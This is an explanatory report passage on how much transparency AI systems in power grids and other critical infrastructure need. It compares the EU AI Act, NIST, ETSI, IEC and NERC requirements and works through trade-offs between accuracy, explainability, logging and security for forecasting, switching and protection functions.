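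A fault is harder to correct when the AI itself gave the wrong answer and the monitor had no way to detect it. Engineers can add the case to the training data, but retraining may change the network's behaviour elsewhere. The small decision tree that played Pong was easier to correct because engineers could find the faulty region and fix it by adding one node. With an opaque network, they may be able to block the command that caused the accident but not know what other conditions would lead to the same mistake.

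## What do laws, standards and regulators require?

A utility that has built a safety case still has to convince a regulator, auditor or insurer, who will check the case against written requirements. Some of these requirements are laws, some are technical standards that a company must follow only if a law or contract requires it, and many are only advice. Most address some mix of transparency, accuracy, completeness, error-checking and stability, but few cover what an engineer should do when the most accurate fault detector is also the hardest to explain.

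### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk in Europe

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is a binding law that covers many industries. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

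*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises the European Commission's draft guidelines on this category. Under the draft, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it is a safety component, serves one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and is used by an organisation designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a large grid operator with the designation but not at a small one without it, even though a failing transformer is equally dangerous to people nearby in both cases.

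A safety component has to directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm. Software that only informs staff, cuts costs or improves efficiency does not qualify. For example, software that looks for anomalies in grid stability or shutdown procedures is high-risk, and so is a system that adjusts traffic lights. A demand forecaster is not high-risk if other equipment handles the core safety functions, nor is a system that only gives traffic managers information.

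Closed-loop controllers are harder to classify. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, another law firm's guide, describes two general ways a system can qualify as a safety component: its purpose is to prevent harm, or its failure would endanger health, safety or property. A neural network that adjusts voltage to save energy would qualify in the second way if nothing else kept the voltage within limits. But the infrastructure guidelines exclude optimisation software without a direct protective function. The Act's introductory text also describes infrastructure safety components as parts the infrastructure can function without, so a voltage controller might not qualify because the grid depends on it.

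A Simplex design, with a conventional monitor and fallback, would probably keep the neural network out of the category. The draft excludes a gas pipeline maintenance tool where existing safety systems still work independently, and the same reasoning seems to apply here. This gives utilities a legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to separate the AI from the safety function.

These interpretations could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

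For trains and civil aircraft, the EU AI Act relies mainly on each industry's own legislation to bring in AI requirements, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). In 2026, lawmakers also moved machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, a commentary critical of the change, warns that the Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the machinery rules. Until then, an AI emergency brake on a forklift has no equivalent set of AI-specific legal requirements.

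### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

Article 13, on transparency, requires the provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) to make the system's operation clear enough for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the conditions that could reduce that accuracy, and the arrangements for human oversight. They must also cover the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A separate article requires the system to record events automatically.

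Article 13 of the EU AI Act does not require an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation of each output. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, but excludes critical infrastructure, so a household that lost power because of a high-risk grid system could not use that right to demand an explanation.

Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on automation.

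The experiments on operators suggest that a provider could supply all of this information and still not achieve effective oversight. To find out whether oversight is effective, the provider would need to test the display with the people who will use it and include wrong recommendations in those tests.

A stop button is also useful only if the system has a safe state in which it can stop. In the voltage example, an operator who switched off the AI at a deviation of 6 would be too late.

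Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. It also requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and suggests backup or fail-safe plans for this. If a system keeps learning after installation, the provider must limit the risk that the system's biased outputs distort its future inputs. These rules cover accuracy, error-checking and parts of stability, but they do not include a mathematical test of whether a physical process will settle after a disturbance.

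Article 10 contains the main requirements on completeness. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Providers must also look for gaps in the data. A data archive with no records of ice storms would be a problem under this article if the system has to work during ice storms.

Under Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, providers must consider how these requirements affect one another and find an "appropriate balance" that reduces risk. The remaining risk must also be acceptable. The article does not rank the requirements, so a provider could use it to justify either an opaque detector that misses far fewer faults or a slightly less accurate one that engineers can correct.

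The provider makes most of these judgements first. For critical infrastructure in Annex III, it checks its own compliance without needing an outside assessor's approval. Authorities can examine the system later, and breaches of these duties can lead to fines. For a large company, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

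The EU AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but gives no number for it. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) proposes a benchmark based on what people could use instead of the AI system. The paper was published by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, and has no legal force.

Under this proposal, a new system should be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task. If a conventional technical system already does the task better than people, its accuracy is the minimum. Other AI systems are included in the comparison once they count as the state of the art. Their accuracy must have been established for a reasonable time, so that one exceptional product doesn't set the standard for everyone.

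Suppose inspectors find 80% of cracked insulators in photographs, and a conventional image-processing program finds 86%. A provider has an interpretable model that finds 88% and an opaque one that finds 93%. Both exceed the minimum of 86%, so the provider could choose the interpretable model and give up five percentage points.

A few years later, 93% might be normal for opaque detectors. If the minimum rose to 93%, the interpretable model would no longer meet it, even though its performance had not changed. Schnurr would allow exceptions for systems with important benefits to society if the provider proved that those benefits outweigh the risks of lower accuracy.

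The choice of measure could matter more than the minimum score. When faults are rare, a system that never raises an alarm could easily have higher overall accuracy than a skilled operator who raises a few false alarms. Schnurr recommends agreeing on suitable measures and test data for each field. For rare faults, those measures would have to include recall, the share of actual faults that a system detects. A system could also have a higher average detection rate than people while missing the kind of fault most likely to kill someone.

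Schnurr argues that information about a system's performance and limits will generally be enough for people to interpret its output, though rules for particular fields could still require interpretable models or post-hoc explanations where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. This is a permissive reading of Article 13 that rests partly on the view that interpretability regularly reduces accuracy. The comparisons on tabular data were less clear-cut. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, although, according to the paper, its sponsors are not responsible for its contents.

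### The deadline comes before most of the standards

Providers would normally consult harmonised standards to learn what "appropriate" means in practice. These are European technical standards that the Commission requests and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management at AI providers, and were still developing the rest. A quality-management standard can require a company to set and review accuracy targets, but it doesn't set the recall that a fault detector must achieve.

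In 2026, partly because of these delays, EU lawmakers passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that moved the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for safety components in products under Annex I will follow on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. If the standards are late again, providers will have to interpret the Act's articles themselves.

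According to McCann FitzGerald, a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An opaque detector that a private utility installs in November 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting Articles 13 to 15.

This exemption could discourage improvements. A utility might keep an outdated model even as drift reduces its accuracy, because a major redesign would bring it under the Act. Routine retraining may not count as a significant change, but a utility would want to check this before relying on the exemption.

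### NIST leaves the balance to the organisation

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act for these systems. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework covers similar topics in its list of characteristics of trustworthy AI. One of them, "valid and reliable", is the foundation for the others and includes accuracy and robustness. Accountability and transparency relate to every other characteristic.

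The framework treats both an accurate but opaque system and a transparent but inaccurate one as undesirable. It also notes that accuracy and robustness can conflict. For example, a detector that ignores small changes in a waveform tolerates sensor noise better, but it may miss a power line that has fallen on dry ground.

An analysis can show engineers how large a trade-off is, but NIST points out that it doesn't settle which side to choose. Suppose an interpretable detector misses eight more faults a year than an opaque one, but engineers can correct it in a day instead of a month. Whether the quicker correction is worth the extra missed faults depends on how much harm each fault could cause and how often the detector will need correcting. In its framework, NIST asks organisations to settle such questions transparently and to be able to justify their decisions. A utility could therefore choose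 an opaque model, but it should be open about its reasons.

NIST is preparing a more specific document, a profile for critical infrastructure. The concept note it published in April, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), lists explainability as a stringent requirement alongside deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. A deterministic system always gives the same output from the same starting state and input. A system that degrades gracefully loses functions gradually under bad conditions, and a fail-safe system moves to a safe state when it breaks.

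A system can meet one of these four requirements without meeting another. A neural network with fixed parameters can be deterministic without being explainable, and a readable controller can still fail dangerously if its sensor breaks. The concept note does not rank the four requirements.

Sheh and Stanley give eight examples of infrastructure AI with features that could make it more trustworthy. Three mention transparency or reasons that people can trace. Others rely on tested limits, performance guarantees, redundant safety systems or conventional fail-safe controllers. One example is a system that optimises operations, degrades gracefully in adverse conditions and alerts its human supervisors. Transparency in that case means telling people that the system is not working normally, which may be more urgent than showing them how it calculates.

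NIST's concept note, *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, announces that the profile is also meant to address trade-offs between AI techniques, but it doesn't yet give guidance on them. It invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work. No public draft of the profile appears to have been released by November 2026. NIST is revising the main framework too, so a utility that adopts the current version should expect changes.

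### ETSI asks for more documents than measurements

ETSI's 2025 specification is mainly about transparency and explicability. A company can adopt it voluntarily, or a customer can require it in a contract. ETSI does not guarantee that following the specification satisfies any law.

The wording uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. System documentation shall explain the system's purpose and the role of AI in it, in terms a person without technical training can understand. It shall also identify each data source and state how to verify that it is authentic, what the data are for, and who is liable for correcting errors. Engineers have to keep this description up to date as they add components.

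The specification is weaker on completeness. It strongly recommends, but does not require, documenting the methods used to judge data quality. A utility could therefore meet the documentation requirements by identifying ten years of weather records and their purpose, without showing whether those records include enough ice storms.

The accuracy rules leave a similar gap. Designers "shall" publish the accuracy they expect, the measure they use and the target level, but they only "should" use precision and recall as measures. The manufacturer of the box that never raises an alarm could therefore meet the requirement by publishing its 99.99% overall accuracy. It would have to report its recall of zero only if it also followed the recommendation.

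ETSI illustrates the difference with a door that uses facial recognition. The system admits 100 people, 98 of them correctly, so its precision is 98%. That figure leaves out the people wrongly locked outside. The system should have admitted 120 people, so its recall is 98/120, or about 82%.

The specification recommends measuring both figures on live data as well as stored data. ETSI also notes that reliable measurement needs a known input, which makes this difficult for a fault detector. On a live grid, nobody knows how many faults the detector missed until crews or other equipment find them. A utility could add known faults to a copy of the live data, but it would then measure recall only for the faults it thought to add.

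Each record in an event log must contain enough information to show what triggered the event. Recording the time, the software versions, and the hardware and data involved is only recommended.

### Safety standards concentrate on the consequences of failure

Engineers had rules for dangerous equipment long before neural networks became common. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, they identify a hazard, decide how much a safety function must reduce the risk, and assign the function one of four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and the highest requires fewer than one per 100 million hours.

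The standard controls software faults mainly by recommending methods of specification, design and testing, with stricter methods at higher levels. Engineers do not have to test software for 100 million hours to meet these targets. An annex to the 2010 edition lists simplicity and understandability among the properties of a good software design, along with completeness, correctness, predictable behaviour and fault tolerance. People need to understand a design to find its faults.

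That approach suits a short program for a pressure valve better than a network with a million parameters. The same edition discourages using artificial intelligence to correct faults at all but the lowest safety level. This entry covers only that use of AI and does not ban neural networks from every safety system, but a developer would still struggle to apply the usual methods to a neural network. IEC 61508 is not itself a law, but regulators and customers often require it or standards based on it.

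ISO and IEC addressed the problem in *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469. This technical report offers guidance and sets no requirements. It groups AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can apply existing functional-safety standards in full.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the necessary evidence.
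- Class III: no known set of methods provides that evidence.

The report also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that is kept separate from one. For example, a neural network that decides when to shut down a boiler needs much stronger evidence than one that adjusts the boiler for efficiency while a conventional device handles shutdown. The report's risk factors include transparency and explainability, the degree of automation, the complexity of the environment and resistance to attack. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that would set actual requirements.

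Aviation has the most detailed approach to models that nobody can fully explain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set it out in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work with a person as part of a team (Level 2).

EASA separates explanations for developers and investigators from explanations for the pilot or controller using the system. It also asks developers to define the operating domain, check that the data cover it, and test the model's stability and robustness. If developers cannot explain the model well enough, EASA allows them to partly offset the resulting risk with additional safeguards, such as a monitor or a backup.

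The 2024 guidance is not binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications based on this work, in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. A company seeking approval for an aircraft must still meet the existing safety rules, whatever software it uses.

Nuclear regulators in Britain, the United States and Canada took a similar approach in their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which sets no new legal requirements. The regulators suggest judging an AI system by how independently it acts and what would happen if it failed. A program that searches maintenance reports therefore needs far less scrutiny than one that could influence a reactor's control rods. Because the failure rate of an AI component is hard to estimate, the regulators also emphasise plant designs that stay safe when the component fails.

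### Rules for the control room

Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. It applies to many kinds of infrastructure. Operational technology means the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers.

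In their non-binding guidance, the agencies treat poor explainability as one risk among several, along with drift, unreliable outputs and the loss of operators' skills. They recommend testing, human oversight and ways for an AI system to fail without disrupting the plant. They also advise strongly against letting language models make safety decisions in these environments. Letting a language model decide to open a breaker would go against this advice even if the model gave a convincing reason.

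Power companies in the United States face mandatory reliability standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves and enforces them. The standards apply to grid operations whether a person, a conventional program or an AI system suggested the action.

Several requirements cover the same properties that engineers want from AI. The operating standards require transmission operators to keep the grid within its limits. One of them, TOP-010, requires procedures for the quality of real-time data and analysis, and a separate monitor that alerts staff if the alarm software fails. Before the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working, and its operators did not realise for more than an hour. The monitor has to detect that the alarms have stopped, but it does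 not have to explain how the alarm software works.

NERC also requires key control-room staff to be certified. Certification gives them responsibility for operating the grid, but it doesn't ensure that they will catch an AI system's mistakes. None of these standards requires an interpretable model.

A Mondaq (2026) article on the legal risks of AI for power generators raises the question of whether a violation caused by an AI decision carries the same penalties as one caused by a person. It also points to NERC's cybersecurity rules on access, vulnerability checks and software changes, which could be hard to meet if a supplier updates a model often. If the supplier replaces a version the utility has tested with one it hasn't, the utility has an engineering problem and possibly a compliance problem. This is a legal commentator's reading of general rules, not a NERC ruling on AI.

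Mondaq reports that by August 2026 no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on the use of AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal examination. The Arizona commission asked electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI for forecasting, procurement and planning. Without guidance, a utility can't be sure what evidence its state commission will expect after an AI system contributes to an outage.

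### Is transparency a goal or a means?

The table compares the main documents by what they ask for and how they handle conflicts.

| Document | Transparency | Other properties | Binding? | When requirements conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enough to interpret and use the output; event logs | Appropriate accuracy, representative data, resilience to errors, consistent performance | Yes, from December 2027 for Annex III systems | The provider finds an "appropriate balance" |
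| NIST framework | Information suited to each person's role | Validity and reliability as the foundation | No | The organisation decides by context and justifies its choice |
| Sheh and Stanley's concept note | Explainability and traceable reasons | Deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation, fail-safe operation | No | Left to the future profile |
| ETSI specification | Purpose, data sources, liability and logged events | Published accuracy; data-quality methods recommended | Only if a contract or law requires it | No rule for accuracy against explicability |
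| IEC 61508 | Understandable design | Risk targets, correctness, predictability, fault tolerance | Only if a contract or law requires it | No specific rule; the safety target still applies |
| TR 5469 | One of several risk factors | Evidence suited to the technology and its use | No | No fixed ranking |
| EASA guidance | Separate explanations for developers and users | Data coverage, stability, robustness | No | Extra safeguards can offset limited explainability |
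| Nuclear regulators' paper | Part of the wider case for safety | Plant stays safe if the AI fails | No | More scrutiny for greater autonomy and worse consequences |
| Operational technology guidance | Poor explainability is a risk | Testing, oversight, safe failure | No | Keep language models out of safety decisions |
| NERC standards | No requirement for interpretable models | Operating limits, data quality, alarm monitoring | Yes | No AI-specific rule; operating limits still apply |

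Most of these documents treat transparency as a means to an end. Article 13 requires enough of it for the deployer to use the output properly. In IEC 61508, understandable software is valuable because engineers can check it. EASA makes this clearest, because it allows another safeguard, such as a backup controller, to substitute for transparency when an explanation can't reduce a risk.

Transparency serves accountability as well as safety. ETSI wants evidence that prevents anyone from denying a component's role in an action, and the documentation it calls for has to identify who is liable. NIST likewise holds that accountability depends on transparency. A monitor can prevent a dangerous command from reaching the grid, but an investigator can't find out who approved the software or which version was running unless someone kept a record. Transparency is therefore much harder to replace for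 accountability than for safety.

The documents therefore give stronger support for requiring records than for requiring interpretable models. None specifies how much accuracy an operator may give up for interpretability, such as how many extra missed faults a utility may accept to use a detector that its engineers can understand.

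## How much transparency does a particular function need?

The rules leave most of the balance to the organisation that runs the system, so a utility has to decide how transparent each use of AI should be. Transparency can reduce accuracy. Explanations also take computing time, logs take up storage, and both can give an attacker or a competitor information that would otherwise be hard to get.

### Explanations take time to compute

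An interpretable model needs no extra calculation to explain its output, because the steps that lead to the output are the explanation. The decision tree in the 14-substation experiment, for example, reached each action after at most about 18 questions.

A post-hoc explanation can take far longer to compute than the output it explains. Suppose a fault detector takes one millisecond to score a set of readings. KernelSHAP might test 2,000 groups of inputs and average each group over 100 past cases, which means running the detector 200,000 times. Those runs would take 200 seconds on one processor, or about two seconds on 100 processors. Using 10 past cases instead of 100 would reduce the one-processor time to 20 seconds but make the result less exact. Faster methods exist for some kinds of model, including ensembles of trees.

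Checks on the output also add delay. Stewart and colleagues point out that building physical limits into a model takes more processing power, while checking them afterwards can mean starting again if the output fails. If an adviser needs 20 seconds for each recommendation and the check rejects the first two, the operator waits a minute before seeing anything.

The time it takes to produce an explanation matters only when someone is waiting for it. A utility can compute explanations of yesterday's forecasts overnight. It can also explain a split-second decision days later, as long as it has kept the inputs and the model version that made the decision.

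### Choosing what to log

ETSI warns that recording every decision in detail could overload a system, but this risk is much greater for some functions than for others. An AI adviser that makes a recommendation every five minutes makes 288 a day. Even if each record includes a one-megabyte snapshot of the grid, the log grows by only 288 megabytes a day, so the utility can keep everything.

A protection device, which disconnects faulty equipment automatically, produces far more data. Suppose it examines the grid 4,800 times a second and stores eight four-byte readings each time. That comes to about 13 gigabytes a day, or 13 terabytes for 1,000 devices, not counting software versions or explanations.

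Engineers can instead hold the last few seconds of readings in temporary memory and save them permanently only when something happens. Two seconds of these readings take up about 0.3 megabytes. This is compatible with the specification, because ETSI wants the rationale for a decision to be clear but does not require a detailed record of each one.

If the device saves its readings only when it opens a circuit breaker, it will keep no record of a fault that it missed. It should therefore also save them when it receives an outside signal, such as one from a neighbouring device that detects the same fault. Engineers could save one ordinary decision in a million at random as well. This would add about 415 records a day, which they could search for problems that no trigger was designed to catch.

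### What openness can give away

Someone can copy a model by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. A linear model with 50 inputs has the form

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅₀x₅₀

It contains 51 unknown numbers, so 51 suitable queries are enough to find them all. Explanations make this easier. In a linear model, SHAP's share for an input is its weight times the gap between its reading and its average. Comparing two cases therefore gives

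weight = change in the input's share / change in its reading

An attacker who sees exact shares for two cases that differ in every reading can calculate all 50 weights, and then b₀ from either score. This takes two queries instead of the 51 needed with scores alone. Copying a large neural network takes many more queries, but an attacker can still learn things from its explanations that its outputs do not reveal.

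An attacker may gain more from what a copied model reveals about the grid than from the model itself. In their 2025 assessment for Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart and colleagues describe hypothetical attacks in which someone uses a stolen forecasting model to take advantage of the utility in electricity markets, or uses a stolen controller to rehearse disturbances offline. They also consider how outputs from a fault-location model might reveal the layout of the local network, and how an outage system might reveal which customers the utility reconnects first.

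Secrecy is a weak defence too. ETSI applies a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs published for cryptography in 1883: a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The comparison is only partly convincing for a power grid, because a utility can replace a stolen key in minutes but can't quickly replace a transmission line whose weakness has become public. ETSI also acknowledges that methods for protecting an open model from theft are still under development.

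A partial remedy is to give people different levels of access. An operator can see the reasons for the current recommendation, a maintenance engineer can see the model and its test results, and an outside assessor can examine everything under a confidentiality agreement. The public might get only the system's purpose, its measured performance and the name of whoever is responsible for it. The utility can also round the numbers in explanations and limit how many queries each user can make. Rounding makes copying harder but the explanation less exact.

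Tiered access also helps protect trade secrets. ETSI does not intend its transparency requirements to override intellectual property protections, but it considers full openness to assessors reasonable for a high-risk system. European law doesn't require an outside assessor for most infrastructure AI, so a utility that wants one should put the right to inspect in the purchase contract. The supplier could also deposit the model with an independent party who may open it only after an accident.

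Much of the useful evidence isn't secret. For example, a utility can run data from its own past faults through a supplier's detector and count the misses without learning how the detector works.

### The factors that matter most

According to RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*, there is no widely adopted way to assess how AI affects the resilience of infrastructure. Engineers can still narrow down how much transparency a function needs by considering how bad a failure could be, how much time people have to act, whether an independent check exists, whether anyone can reverse the action, and who needs the information.

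Stewart and colleagues used nine criteria for severity, including safety, the size and length of an outage, cost, and how hard it would become for people to reason about the system. They rated the consequences if an attacker interfered with the AI and, separately, the consequences of not using AI at all.

| Use | If someone attacks the AI | If the utility does without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Lowest | Low |
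| Locating or detecting faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

These ratings make a stronger case for accepting an opaque model in fault detection than in autonomous control, because more is lost by doing without AI and an attack does less damage. The ratings are expert judgements about attacks, and ordinary mistakes could follow a different pattern. Stewart and colleagues also warn that the same use could be rated moderate at one utility and high at another, depending on how much people rely on it.

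In February 2026, Jones, Stewart and colleagues published *Cognito Framework Workbook*, a follow-up for utilities. They sort uses into four levels of consequence and recommend stricter safeguards at higher levels. They ask utilities to consider three kinds of failure: the AI is unavailable, wrong or too slow. They also ask how operators will know when to trust an output, and suggest confidence indicators, explanations and fixed thresholds for calling in a person. They do not prescribe one of these for each level, so a utility could decide that a threshold is enough.

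Severity also depends on what the software is allowed to do. *SAFERai.power*, a project of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in the United States, is developing an assessment that considers consequence, autonomy, access to other systems and "write authority", which is permission to change something. Its four levels of autonomy are advice, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. Safeguards become stronger as autonomy and possible consequences increase. A demand forecast that staff read in a report would therefore need fewer safeguards than the same forecast sent straight to software that starts power plants.

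T&D World reports that more than 25 organisations have joined as founding members, including large utilities and NERC, but also Microsoft and NVIDIA, which sell AI products. EPRI says that members who pay a higher fee get no extra control over the framework. It plans to publish version 1.0, including guidance on evidence, 13 to 18 months into the project, and the full toolkit in 2028. Utilities choosing a system now can therefore use the framework's factors but not a finished set of tiers.

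The time available limits who can use an explanation. An independent check, such as a runtime monitor, makes the model's inner workings less important.

Whether people can undo an action affects when they need transparency. Ward contrasts a project where people have to explain accidents afterwards, perhaps for legal reasons, with one where no accident is acceptable, so engineers have to predict the model's behaviour beforehand. A good log may be enough for an action that staff can reverse without harm, but if the action is irreversible, an explanation after the fact can only help prevent the next accident.

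Ward also suggests explaining a model's output in conditions where the model is known to perform poorly, so that people can challenge it. For example, an operator's screen could stay simple on ordinary days and show more detail during an ice storm, because the model was trained on few examples of them.

For three common grid functions, these factors lead to different requirements.

| Function | Before use | During use | Afterwards |
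|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead demand forecast | Data sources, and errors for each type of day | Range of likely demand, and a warning about unusual weather | Comparison with actual demand; explanations for developers |
| Switching adviser with five minutes to decide | Tested limits, and a comparison of readable and opaque models | Key readings with their times, predicted effects and an alternative | Log of each recommendation and the operator's response |
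| Protection device acting in milliseconds | Logic or limits that engineers can verify | No explanation for a person to read | Saved readings, settings and software version |

### A day-ahead demand forecast

Forecasters have hours to check tomorrow's forecast, and the next day they can compare it with actual demand. A year gives 8,760 hourly comparisons. If a new model is consistently worse than repeating last week's demand, the utility will find out quickly.

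A forecasting error is usually reversible, because operators can start another plant or buy power during the day. But this depends on how much they hold in reserve. If demand is 10,000 megawatts and the forecast is 2% too low, operators need another 200 megawatts, which a reserve of 500 megawatts covers. If the forecast is 8% too low during a cold snap, they need 800 megawatts, which is 300 more than the reserve.

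An opaque model is therefore reasonable here if it is more accurate, including on the coldest and hottest days. Operators need a range of likely demand and a warning when the weather is unlike anything in the training data. They have little use for a list of the inputs behind each of 24 hourly figures. Developers do need that list when errors start to grow, to work out whether the cause is a faulty weather feed or, say, a new data centre.

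Some forecasting tools are fairly easy to inspect. In *AI systems in the energy sector*, Heymann, Huang and colleagues describe one that European transmission operators use for studies weeks to years ahead. It relies partly on linear regression, and they did not classify it as a black box. A utility could use a model like this as a baseline and switch to an opaque one only if the difference in accuracy would change how much reserve the utility has to hold.

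### A switching adviser with five minutes to decide

A wrong switching action can overload a line within seconds. An operator can often switch the equipment back, but not always before protection devices disconnect the overloaded line, which shifts its power to other lines. A switching error therefore has much more serious consequences than an ordinary forecasting error and leaves much less time to correct it.

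Suppose that, out of the five minutes, the adviser takes 20 seconds to produce a recommendation, a simulator takes 10 seconds to test it, and the switching takes 60. The operator has 210 seconds left. Reading the screen might take 60 of those and a call to a substation 120, which leaves 30 seconds to think. A SHAP explanation that took 200 seconds to compute would use up nearly all of the operator's 210 seconds.

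The most useful information is therefore what the operator can check quickly. The screen should show the few readings that the recommendation depends on, when each was taken, and the predicted load on the most heavily loaded lines after switching. The simulator should calculate those loads separately from the adviser, so that its result can reveal a bad action even if the adviser's explanation is wrong. An old reading would still cause errors in both.

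Stewart and colleagues want "no black boxes in the control room", but they would accept an opaque model with an added explanation and do not require the model itself to be interpretable. They suggest that even one sentence of explanation can help, such as saying that the AI changed a setting because high load had pushed a voltage past its limit. Added explanations can be wrong, so one based on readings the operator can verify is safer than one based only on a post-hoc method.

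They also recommend running a new system alongside human decisions for some months, then having people approve its actions. A utility might let the system act alone, for example, once 99% of its recommendations have proved correct. At that rate, an adviser that makes 288 recommendations a day would still make about three mistakes a day. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the mistakes are, so the utility should examine each one before it stops requiring the operator's approval.

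Heymann and colleagues reached a similar view of full automation. They compared six uses of AI and rated automatic control of the grid's layout as the riskiest. They thought an assistant for operators was more feasible.

### A protection device that acts in milliseconds

A protection device may have only a few cycles of a 60-hertz current, about 17 milliseconds each, to detect a short circuit and open a breaker. A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds just to react to a light, so an explanation on a screen cannot help anyone intervene in time.

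Engineers need to understand a device, or the limits placed on it, before they install it. A conventional relay might open a breaker when the current stays above a threshold for a set time. An engineer can calculate its response to every fault in a study and check that it works with neighbouring relays. Stewart and colleagues warn that wrong decisions by an AI system in this role could lead to cascading outages.

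Field devices also have limited computing power and storage, so an AI model may have to be small, but being small doesn't make it interpretable. A neural network with 2,000 weights fits on a modest chip, yet a person still can't follow how it produces its output.

Adding a conventional relay beside the AI can reduce missed faults or false disconnections, but not both at once. If either device can open the breaker, the AI can't prevent the relay from clearing a fault, but the AI's false alarms will disconnect healthy lines. If each device has one false alarm a year, the line disconnects unnecessarily twice a year. If both devices have to agree, false disconnections become rare, but a fault that either one misses stays on the line. Engineers have to decide which mistake is worse in the part of the grid they are protecting.

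A safer use for an opaque model is to analyze the grid every few minutes and propose new settings within a range that engineers have approved, while the conventional relay continues to make the split-second decision. This leaves time for software, and perhaps a person, to check each proposal.

After an event, investigators need the saved waveforms, the settings and the exact software version. If an AI model made the decision, they can rerun the model on the saved waveforms and compute any explanation they want without delaying the device.

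### When a less accurate model leaves fewer errors

For the switching adviser, a readable model might be safer even if it makes more mistakes, because operators might catch more of them. The figures in this comparison are invented. An opaque model is wrong in 2% of cases and operators catch 10% of its errors. An interpretable model is wrong in 3% of cases and they catch 50%. In general,

errors left = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

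so the opaque model leaves 2% × 0.9 = 1.8%, and the interpretable model leaves 3% × 0.5 = 1.5%. In 1,000 recommendations, that is 18 uncaught errors against 15. The two are equal when

3% × (1 − catch rate) = 1.8%

which gives a catch rate of 40%. If operators catch fewer than 40% of the interpretable model's errors, the opaque model leaves fewer.

Operators would thus have to catch four times as large a share of errors with the interpretable model as with the opaque one. The experiments on operators give little reason to expect this, since clearer displays often did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice. A utility would have to measure both catch rates with its own staff.

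An automatic check can reverse the result. Suppose software removes 80% of each model's errors before the operator sees them, leaving 4 errors per 1,000 recommendations from the opaque model and 6 from the interpretable one. If operators still catch 10% of the opaque model's errors and 50% of the interpretable model's, they miss 3.6 and 3.0, so the interpretable model is still better. But the software probably removes the obvious errors, which are the ones operators would have noticed. If operators catch only 20% of the interpretable model's remaining errors and still catch 10% of the opaque model's, they miss 4.8 and 3.6, so the opaque model is better.

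The formula also leaves out correct advice that operators reject. And it counts all errors equally, even though three extra errors that waste a little energy are better than one that causes a blackout.

Operators cannot catch a protection device's errors in time, so the comparison starts with the opaque model's 2% error rate against the interpretable model's 3%. Transparency can still help before installation. If engineers who read the interpretable model find and correct a third of its errors without adding new ones, its error rate also falls to 2%.

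### Why one overall score can mislead

Averaging a system's scores for accuracy, stability, speed and transparency can be misleading, because high accuracy can't make up for a decision that comes too late. Suppose a protection device scores 10 out of 10 for everything except speed, where it scores 1 because it takes 200 milliseconds and the equipment can survive a fault for only 100. Its average is 7.75. A device that scores 7 for everything has a lower average, but it disconnects the fault in time.

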